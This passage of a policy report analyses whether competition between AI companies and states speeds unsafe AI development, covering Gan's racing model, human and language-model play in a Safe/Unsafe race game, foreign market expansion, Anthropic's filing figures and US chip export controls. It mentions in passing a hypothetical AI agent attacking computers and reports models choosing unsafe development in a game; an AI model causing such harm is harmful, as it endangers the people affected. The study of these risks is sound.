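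A government can also shield companies from losses. If this made a company count only half of the hazard it otherwise would, the threshold would double to 16.5 per cent. No government could compensate a company after the kind of catastrophe Gan has in mind, so this applies mainly to smaller accidents, where a cap on lawsuits or the hope of a rescue could make managers less careful. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a company will deploy AI agents without checking their work if failure would cost it less than the checks, leaving the rest of the risk to others. They want liability rules that make companies pay for such failures.

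The government could instead change the number of rivals. With one company, N = 1, the contested prize disappears from the formula and the threshold falls to 0.25 per cent, the same as under a common rule. But if a government merges its companies because it fears a foreign competitor, the merged company still has a rival. If the two competed on the baseline terms, N would be 2 and the threshold 5 per cent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out the same problem in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI development. In the scenario, rivalry between states leads governments to take closer control of the leading companies and consolidate them, but the mistrust behind this also prevents the states from verifying each other's promises.

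The biggest difference between states and companies may be that states value their relative position for its own sake. A company can be happy with second place if the market is large enough, but a government that fears attack or coercion may care more about how its AI compares with its rivals' than about how advanced its own AI is.

That concern could harm safety through a trade-off that Catalini and colleagues describe. The same scarce experts can either extend what AI agents can do or keep them aligned, so time spent on one is unavailable for the other. Alignment also weakens as agents take on more work than people can feasibly check. A state that pushed its experts towards capability to stay ahead would therefore reduce alignment work while increasing the need for it.

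In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of national AI power, a state can improve its relative position by building up its own computing capacity or by degrading its adversary's. The model allows for an arms race if governments come to judge their power mainly against that of their adversaries. Companies have fewer lawful ways to damage a competitor, so competition between them is less likely to take this form.

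In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model countries that race to put a risky technology into use even though waiting would teach them more about it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects states' investment in safety. Both problems are probably worse between states than between companies in one country, because employees who move between companies take knowledge with them, while governments guard military secrets.

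Governments could also make companies race harder just by convincing them that a head start lasts. In Gan's model, doubling κ pushes three companies to the maximum research share and raises the risk to 81 per cent, while halving it cuts their research share to 8 per cent and the risk to 49 per cent. David Sacks's remark that "every month counts" implies that κ is high. People who expect rivals to copy any breakthrough within months think κ is low, or that the prize is small. This disagreement matters more for the speed of the race than the number of companies does.

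### What happens when people play the race

Evidence from outside AI suggests that competition doesn't always speed up development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites economic research finding that more competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it. It also cites tournament experiments in which people took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward.

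Their own experiment paired volunteers from an online platform. Each person ran a company developing a technology, and in every round chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 if the two were level.

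Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. Their chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

These rules give players a strong incentive to be slightly careless. Two players who always chose Safe would earn an average of 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they would average 61 points at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. But a player who chose Unsafe just once in a nine-round game against an opponent who always chose Safe would win outright, and could expect about 99 points even at the highest maximum risk.

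Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no significant difference. They also predicted that players who had shown a taste for risk in a separate task would choose Unsafe more often, but those players did not.

The results that support the idea of a race come from analyses that were not planned in advance, covering 338 people. The clearest result is that people tended to copy their opponents. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This fits the common argument that one company's haste makes others hurry.

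The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is much weaker, although the title presents it as the main finding. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, being further ahead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

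The experiment also has no group that played without a rival. Everyone faced the same competition, and only the maximum risk differed, so it can't show that rivalry made people less careful than they would have been alone. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the game also leaves out the hazard externality. The experiment is better evidence of how people respond to each other in a race than of whether racing causes the danger.

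### What happens when language models play

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy et al., 2026) compared seven language models with the earlier human players in the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

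Players with similar averages could behave very differently. People varied widely in how they played, while each model mostly kept to a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so the risk alone explained nearly all its choices. An opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it did little to predict what GPT-5-nano would do.

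The wording of the prompt affected the models' choices much more than the competition did. Pham and colleagues gave some models the role of an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, however, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

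The researchers also tried races with three, four and five players, in which two of the models played against copies of themselves. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Neither became steadily less careful as rivals joined, although Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's theoretical model suggests that they would. But the payoffs and the length of the prompt changed along with the number of players, so we can't tell from these results whether extra rivals matter.

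Language models may also not understand the game. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model than the seven in the main comparison, about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the game only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models did not take this test and may do better. If they don't, a model that plays Unsafe might be responding only to the words in its instructions, and not to the danger of losing.

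Game experiments could still help test the theories, because researchers can change one incentive and keep everything else the same. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown to see whether these stop players from copying each other's Unsafe choices. A simpler test would keep the risks the same and change only the winner's reward. If players took just as many risks for 10 points as for 100, it would be hard to attribute their risk-taking to the contested prize.

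## Whether expansion into foreign markets makes companies race harder

A company that sells its AI abroad can earn more by leading the industry, which gives it a reason to hurry. It also has more to lose in a disaster and more customers to serve with the same chips. A larger market has at least five effects on companies, some of which slow development.

| Effect of a larger market | Usual direction | What cancels or reverses it |
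|---|---|---|
| The leader can win more | Faster and less careful | The new sales go to every competitor, whoever leads |
| Companies have more money for research | Faster | Chips or electricity limit research more than money does, or the money pays for safety work |
| New customers use chips that research could have used | Slower | Customers' payments buy more chips than the customers use |
| Companies meet new rivals abroad | Faster | Price cuts leave little profit to spend on research |
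| An accident or a foreign regulator can cost a company more | Slower and more careful | The company can leave the market, or the penalty is small beside the value of leading |

### The leader's prize and everyone's share

In Gan's racing condition, a company accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least this much hazard:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

The threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month for three companies, and a higher threshold means companies race harder. Market size affects the threshold through Π, the contested prize, and B, which each company keeps whether or not it wins, as long as there is no catastrophe. B is the value of a single company at the end of the takeoff period, so an industry of N companies is then worth Π + NB. Sales before then count only if they raise that final value.

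In the table's baseline, B is 1, so the prize is 3, half of the industry's total value of 6. The other rows apply Gan's formula to different kinds of foreign expansion, though he does not discuss foreign sales himself.

| What foreign sales add | Π | B | Threshold per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 8.3% |
| The prize doubles | 6 | 1 | 10.8% |
| The prize and every company's own value double | 6 | 2 | 8.3% |
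| A second market as large as the first, all of it for the leader | 9 | 1 | 12.0% |
| A second market as large as the first, shared equally | 3 | 3 | 4.5% |

Doubling both values leaves the threshold unchanged because a company would then gain twice as much by winning and lose twice as much in a catastrophe. In this model, expansion makes companies race harder only if the leader's prize is a larger share of the new market than of the old one.

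At one extreme in Gan's model, where the prize is three quarters of the industry's value, companies put 95 per cent of their compute into making AI models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent. At the other extreme, where the prize is one quarter, they put in 8.4 per cent and the chance is 49 per cent. Gan assumed the size of the prize rather than measuring it.

The effect of a foreign sale on the race can change over time. A foreign government contract that only one supplier can win is part of the prize until the government signs it. After that, the supplier keeps the income even if a rival overtakes it, and so has something to protect. A wave of new national contracts could therefore speed companies up at first and make them more cautious later.

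### Where the customers are

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of any independent frontier developer, because it had to file its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that, according to an earlier, confidential version of the filing, nearly two thirds of the company's 2025 sales came from the United States. Its revenue that year was about $4.6 billion, so sales in other countries came to a little over $1.5 billion.

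Foreigners make up a much larger share of Anthropic's users than of its revenue. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). People in South Korea, Australia and Singapore used it more per head than Americans did. The shares differ because consumers bring in little of the revenue. In 2025 Anthropic earned $789 million from subscriptions and about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by usage, many of them businesses.

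OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so it doesn't have to publish its revenue by country. Altman said in August 2025 that India was its second-largest market. That month OpenAI began selling Indians a cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, for 399 rupees (under $5) a month, when its standard American subscription cost $20. In November it offered the plan to Indian users free for a year. A country can therefore supply many users but little revenue. OpenAI may hope that these users will pay more later, but until then they use chips and contribute little to the cost of research.

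The *OpenAI for Countries* programme, which began in May 2025, brings in foreign money more directly. OpenAI offers to help governments build data centres in their own countries and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. In return, it expects partner countries to invest in the wider Stargate project, including its American data centres. A country that joins on these terms becomes both a customer of OpenAI and an investor in its computing capacity.

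Chinese developers differ widely in how much they depend on foreign sales. MiniMax, which makes companion chatbots and video tools, earned more than 70 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025. Zhipu earned most of its revenue at home. Both companies' sales were tiny compared with OpenAI's, so even MiniMax's foreign revenue could pay for only a small part of a frontier research programme.

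News reports often say that Chinese models went from about 1 per cent of world use to 15 per cent in a year. The figures come from *State of AI*, a study published in December 2025 by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The study counted more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Chinese open-weight models accounted for as little as 1.2 per cent of weekly tokens in late 2024. They averaged about 13 per cent over the following year and came close to 30 per cent in some weeks.

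The sample covers developers who use OpenRouter and the people who use their applications. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or DeepSeek's own app, companies that buy directly from a developer, and people who run downloaded models on their own computers. Developers who choose OpenRouter can switch models easily and probably care more than most about price, which favours cheap Chinese models. But leaving out downloaded models misses much of the use of Chinese ones. The study is good evidence that Chinese models gained ground quickly among these developers, but it can't measure those models' share of use worldwide.

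The accounts also give some idea of how much of the market rivals could win. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Its revenue rose by about 150 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 45 per cent between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. If he is right, falling behind for a few months can cost a company billions in new sales.

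But Anthropic was still growing, and its existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). A second-place company that is still growing quickly has a valuable business to lose in a catastrophe. These figures cover customers everywhere, so we cannot use them to compare the loyalty of foreign and American customers.

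### More money for research

Anthropic told investors that it plans to reinvest revenue in research, staff and computing, but until recently investors paid for most of the race. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13.07 billion, according to reported accounts summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors. Neither company had to wait for revenue from foreign customers before it could expand its research.

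Foreign sales can still help a company raise money, because investors value it by its expected earnings. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share sale could raise as much as $100 billion. Evidence that businesses in Tokyo and London will pay for Claude helps justify that sum, which is many times what those businesses pay in a year.

Customers now also cover much more of the cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55 per cent of its $16.3 billion in revenue. A year earlier, the share was 201 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If this continues, foreign sales will matter more to the pace of research than they did when investors covered the losses.

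According to a rough estimate using Gan's formulas, the takeoff period would last about 14.4 months instead of 18 if every company had twice as much compute throughout and still spent half of it on capability research. The gain is limited because Gan assumes that doubling research compute makes research only about 1.4 times as fast.

Revenue from foreign markets speeds up research only if it can buy more chips. Developers have to book most of their computing capacity years ahead, so revenue from a new market may not speed up research until much later. If chip factories are running at full capacity, companies with more money may pay more for the same chips. One company could then gain at another's expense without any increase in the industry's total research.

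Extra revenue can also pay for precautions. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs roughly the same whether it has a million users or a hundred million, so a company with more customers can afford more tests per model. Gan's model leaves out this benefit because he assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, not on how many chips it uses. In his model, more compute therefore speeds up capability research without helping safety research. If safety researchers could use the extra chips well, growth would be less dangerous than it is in his model.

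The race can also drive expansion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. They include contracts worth $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, which Anthropic must pay regardless of how much it uses. A company with such commitments needs many more customers, and foreign markets are an obvious place to find them. The commitments would then explain both its fast research and its foreign sales.

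### Customers and researchers use the same chips

Serving customers takes computing power away from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies how a single company should divide its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Anthropic describes its own compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has usually exceeded supply. In the short run, serving a new customer in Korea therefore means taking capacity from research or from another customer.

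Growth in a company's total compute limits how much such diversion slows research. The paper's main example starts from the same division of compute as Gan's racing model, with 45 per cent for customers. If the company halved the share for capability research, it would finish after 22.1 months instead of 18. Because its total compute keeps growing, it does its later research with many more chips. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months instead of about four.

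Expansion into foreign markets can change both a company's total compute and how it divides that compute between capability research and other uses. If a company doubled its compute but cut the share for capability research from 50 to 25 per cent, its researchers would have as many chips as before and the pace of research would not change. Selling abroad therefore speeds up research only if it pays for more new chips than the foreign customers use.

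Gan mainly asks who should give up compute when a regulator wants more safety research. Capability research continues at the same pace if customers give it up, whereas taking it from capability researchers delays better models but gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. The regulator in his model wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe, but can't take away more than 11.5 per cent of the services customers would normally get during the period, or delay any stage by more than 12 months.

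If the company holds its compute shares constant, it can raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent by cutting the customers' share to 35.2 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to about 58 per cent. If it does more of the safety work early, it can reduce the chance to about 51 per cent with the same cut to customers' compute, because early discoveries make all the later models safer.

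Whether taking compute for safety from customers or from capability research sacrifices less value depends on how much compute customers could use once capability research finishes and frees its chips. In the main example, the company should take the compute from customers if they could then use more than 63.5 per cent of the total, and from capability research if they could use less. Finishing the research increases the value of the services customers get by 64 per cent if they can use all the freed chips, so any delay loses them a lot of that value, but by only 13 per cent if they can use no more than their original share.

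Gan doesn't apply this result to foreign markets, but a larger market makes it more likely that customers could use the released chips. Foreign demand would then take chips from capability research today, but it would also make finishing that research more valuable.

Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers used at most 38 per cent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The remainder, at least 62 and then 73 per cent, includes free users and the company's own use of Claude as well as research and model development, so it can't all be counted as research spending.

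The distinction matters to Gan's result because, if capability research takes up more than 64 per cent of a company's compute, the company gives up less by taking safety compute from research than from customers, however much customers could use. The estimates he cites fall on both sides of that threshold. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic put in about 60 per cent in 2025. The fall in OpenAI's share is consistent with a growing number of users competing with researchers for chips, though a smaller share of a bigger budget can still pay for more research.

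Anthropic's customers seem to pay far more than the cost of the compute they use. If Gan's 27 per cent and the reported $8.95 billion cover the same spending, paying customers used at most $2.4 billion of compute in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion. The company had other costs too, but a typical sale probably leaves plenty of money for new chips. Users abroad who pay nothing or get heavy discounts are the most likely exception.

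### Rivals and regulators abroad

When a company enters a foreign market, it usually meets competitors that were already building AI. In Gan's model, by contrast, each added company brings another dangerous system. If Anthropic and DeepSeek start competing for Brazilian customers, the number of systems stays the same, but each company can now lose business to a rival it could previously ignore, which gives it a reason to hurry.

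New rivals also push prices down. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models how AI developers respond to energy costs. When two developers compete in a market of moderate size, their profit margins shrink and each becomes more sensitive to the cost of making its model more capable. In a large enough market, margins stay high enough for both to keep pushing towards the frontier. The model is about electricity, not safety, but the same reasoning applies to other research costs. Expansion is therefore more likely to speed up the race in a large, profitable market than in one where developers undercut each other for customers who pay very little.

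A company that sells to everyone may also help its competitors catch up. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Faster copying makes a lead shorter and therefore less valuable, but a company that expects rivals to copy its current model may also rush to release the next one.

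Foreign regulators can push companies to be more careful. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding an age check and more privacy controls. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea for about two months while the privacy regulator examined it. Both governments got a quick response by threatening access to their markets, although the disputes were about personal data, not dangerous capabilities.

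The European Union's AI Act deals with those capabilities more directly. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $138 million. That fine would be large for most companies but small for a developer that believes a few months' lead is worth billions. The threat of losing access to European customers would be much stronger.

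Companies can also avoid a regulator by staying out of its market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Such a company gives up some sales but can train its models as fast as before. Foreign rules affect the pace of research only if the market is too valuable to leave and the rules cover how developers build and test a model, not just how they sell it.

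An accident in one country can drive away a company's customers in others, because news spreads. A bank in London may drop a supplier whose AI agent has attacked computers in California. If customers punish only the company responsible, a larger market gives each company more reason to be careful. If they lose confidence in the whole industry, competitors bear part of the loss, and the careless company ignores that part.

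In at least one case, growing demand seems not to have overridden caution. Anthropic disclosed in a filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, even though customers wanted more of Claude than it could easily supply. But thezvi concludes from the same filing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own beyond admitting outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its own research. Anthropic may accept a delay to fix a particular weakness and still see general restraint as a danger to its business.

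### One world market or two blocs

Governments and companies have already divided part of the world market. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they operated, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia, where the main American chatbots are not officially available.

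A small change to Gan's formula makes it possible to compare a world market with a divided one. Suppose there are four equal companies. In a world market, all four compete for one prize of 3B. In a divided world, two compete in each bloc for half as much, 1.5B. A catastrophe in either bloc would still destroy all four. If n is the number of companies in a bloc and P is the bloc's prize, the threshold becomes

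V = Nr + Nκ(1 − 1/n)P / (P + nB)

with N still equal to 4, because each company creates a quarter of the danger. The results below use Gan's other baseline inputs.

| Market | Direct rivals | Prize | What each company keeps | Threshold per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world market | 3 | 3B | B | 10.6% |
| Two blocs | 1 | 1.5B | B | 7.4% |
| Two blocs, and each company keeps half as much | 1 | 1.5B | 0.5B | 10.0% |
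| Two blocs, and governments enlarge the prizes | 1 | 3.6B | B | 10.6% |

In the simplest case, dividing the market makes the companies race less hard, because each has only one rival to beat. Most of this benefit disappears if the division also halves what each company keeps. That could happen because a company with fewer customers still pays the full cost of developing a model. All of the benefit disappears if each government raises its home prize from 1.5B to 3.6B, for example by promising military contracts to the leading company.

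Governments have more reason to offer such contracts when the two countries' companies sell in separate markets. When the companies sell to the same customers, each government knows that a trade dispute could hurt its companies, and those companies have a reason to lobby for calmer relations. Separate markets remove that restraint. They also give each side less contact with the other's products, so it may take longer to find out that a rival has pulled ahead. Fudenberg and Koh found that such delays make it harder for companies to sustain a slower pace, and the same problem would arise between governments.

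Companies also can't freely choose between these two situations. Anthropic warns investors that future US controls on advanced chips could "constrain our international expansion", according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). If governments split the market to win a strategic contest, they will probably also give their own developers more support. Companies would then have fewer commercial rivals but more public money to compete for, and the table suggests that the money could easily have the larger effect.

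### Why company accounts can't settle the question

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Over the same years it raised more capital, bought more compute and released much better models. Nobody can tell from its accounts which of these changes made it develop AI faster. Faster development may also have increased foreign sales, because customers abroad buy more when the models improve.

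Comparing countries doesn't show whether foreign expansion makes companies race harder. A company normally trains one model for the whole world, so it has no separate research programmes for Japan and France whose speeds we could compare. Comparing companies is little better, since only a few are at the frontier and they differ in owners, products and attitudes to risk as well as in foreign sales.

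Outsiders also can't easily observe how fast or how carefully a company works. The public sees when a company releases a model, but often not when training began, how long the company tested the model, or which warnings delayed its release. A company might shorten its tests by three weeks in response to foreign competition without anyone outside knowing.

A sudden loss of foreign customers would better show whether foreign markets make companies race harder if nothing else changed at the same time. But when the US order took Fable away from foreigners, officials had also raised doubts about the model's safeguards, and those doubts alone could have made Anthropic more careful. Anthropic itself chose to stop serving Chinese-owned customers, so that decision may have reflected the same concern for security that affects its research.

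Outside evaluators working inside the companies could collect better evidence by recording how much compute each company gives to capability research and to safety research, when it finishes training a model, and how long it tests the model before release. If a government then unexpectedly closed a large market to one company but not to a similar competitor, researchers could compare how both companies behaved before and after the closure.

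## Whether chip export controls slow the rival state

Chip export controls close a market to American companies in order to weaken a rival state, so they affect both competition between companies and rivalry between states. The case for keeping a lead depends on the claim that withholding chips delays China. China clearly has much less compute than the United States. It is harder to tell how much of that shortage the controls caused, and harder still to tell how far the shortage has held back Chinese models.

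### How a control works

Before selling a chip abroad, an exporter has to check how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, who will use it and what for. The answers determine whether the sale needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules. BIS may review applications with a *presumption of denial*, meaning it refuses nearly all of them, or consider each one on its merits.

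BIS measures a chip's power mainly by its *total processing performance* (TPP). This is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Researchers often count other chips in "H100-equivalents".

American law also covers many foreign products made with American technology, so BIS can control the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. If a foreign company breaks the rules, BIS can put it on the *Entity List*, and suppliers then need a licence to send it American technology.

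### Four years of changing rules

The current controls began on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing those chips, and equipment for making chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Without the equipment controls, China could more easily have replaced the chips the controls cut off.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
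|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools going to China | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also covered Chinese companies' foreign offices | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 without ever enforcing it |
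| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Sales to China stopped |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15 per cent of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case, for a 25 per cent share | Beijing made companies seek approval to buy it |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Data centres had 90 days to comply |

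Nvidia responded to the first two rules by designing chips just below the limits. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on the A800 and H800 but kept most of their processing power. BIS closed this gap in 2023.

Allowing H200 sales was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200's total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times as high. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers so that nobody on an American blacklist can use the chips, even over a network. The chips must also pass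 independent tests in the United States, where the government can collect its 25 per cent as a tariff.

The payments give the US government a financial reason to approve sales that it had restricted on security grounds, and they do not make the chips less useful to China's military.

China has also restricted the trade. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Beijing made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026 and often ignored black-market imports. But in August 2026 the market research company TrendForce still considered successful H200 shipments to China "highly uncertain".

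### The remote access rule

The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not expressly say whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. At least as BIS then enforced the law, Chinese companies could therefore rent computing power in Malaysia from chips they could not buy.

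A scandal over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with Chinese customers, made this gap a political problem. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possibly breaking export controls, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. But Commerce had not blacklisted Megaspeed by November 2026, when Jensen Huang left Nvidia for 11 days after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had acted too late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have been trying to avoid a "blow up" with China.

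BIS issued the remote access rule within days and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Officials had been working on such a rule for a long time, so the affair explains its timing better than its content.

Press reports date the rule differently because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on 15 November, filed it for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November. ETV Bharat reports that it took effect immediately, but under the text of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) it took effect on publication, 19 November. The 90-day period therefore ends on 17 February 2027.

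The rule has these main provisions:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- A data centre that already provided that much before the rule must get a licence within 90 days if it wants to continue.
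- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that they will end up in China.
- American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt from the five-country requirement if their suppliers report the shipments.
- Computing power for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users, is exempt from the remote access requirement.

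Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, counting all the chips such customers can use at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, a tiny cluster by frontier standards. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes the diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. If a foreign data centre will not give a supplier enough information about its customers, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a violation.

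The remote access requirement also applies to American companies' data centres abroad, but not to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that the Bureau of Industry and Security will address this gap.

The recommender exemption could be a bigger weakness. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses recommender systems on a huge scale and also builds advanced AI models. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company that is probably ByteDance. BIS would have to find out which chips are used to recommend videos and which are used to train models.

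The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now argues that some rentals were already illegal under the 2023 rule, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

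### Where China's compute comes from

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggling another 22 per cent, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. The Russian technology site ServerNews gives China's total compute as the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including Chinese chips and legal imports. Before the remote access rule, IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent from American-designed chips.

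In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that remote access accounted for more than a third of China's compute. In November, using a new model, it lowered that estimate to about a fifth. It still estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use for frontier training, because data centres abroad group them in larger clusters. The share of all compute therefore understates how much the rule could matter for frontier training.

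*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much AI compute has been smuggled into China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch adds an allowance for undetected smuggling, and its median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total compute at that date.

| What researchers estimated | Method | H100-equivalents | Main uncertainty |
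|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Known cases, plus an allowance for hidden ones | 660,000 (90 per cent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) | How much smuggling goes undetected |
| All Chinese compute, autumn 2026 (IFP) | Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggling and rentals added together | 4.6 million | Two of the four sources are partly hidden |
| Rented compute for frontier training, November 2026 (ChinaTalk) | A model of supply, with data on known sites | 1.2 million | Who the tenants are |

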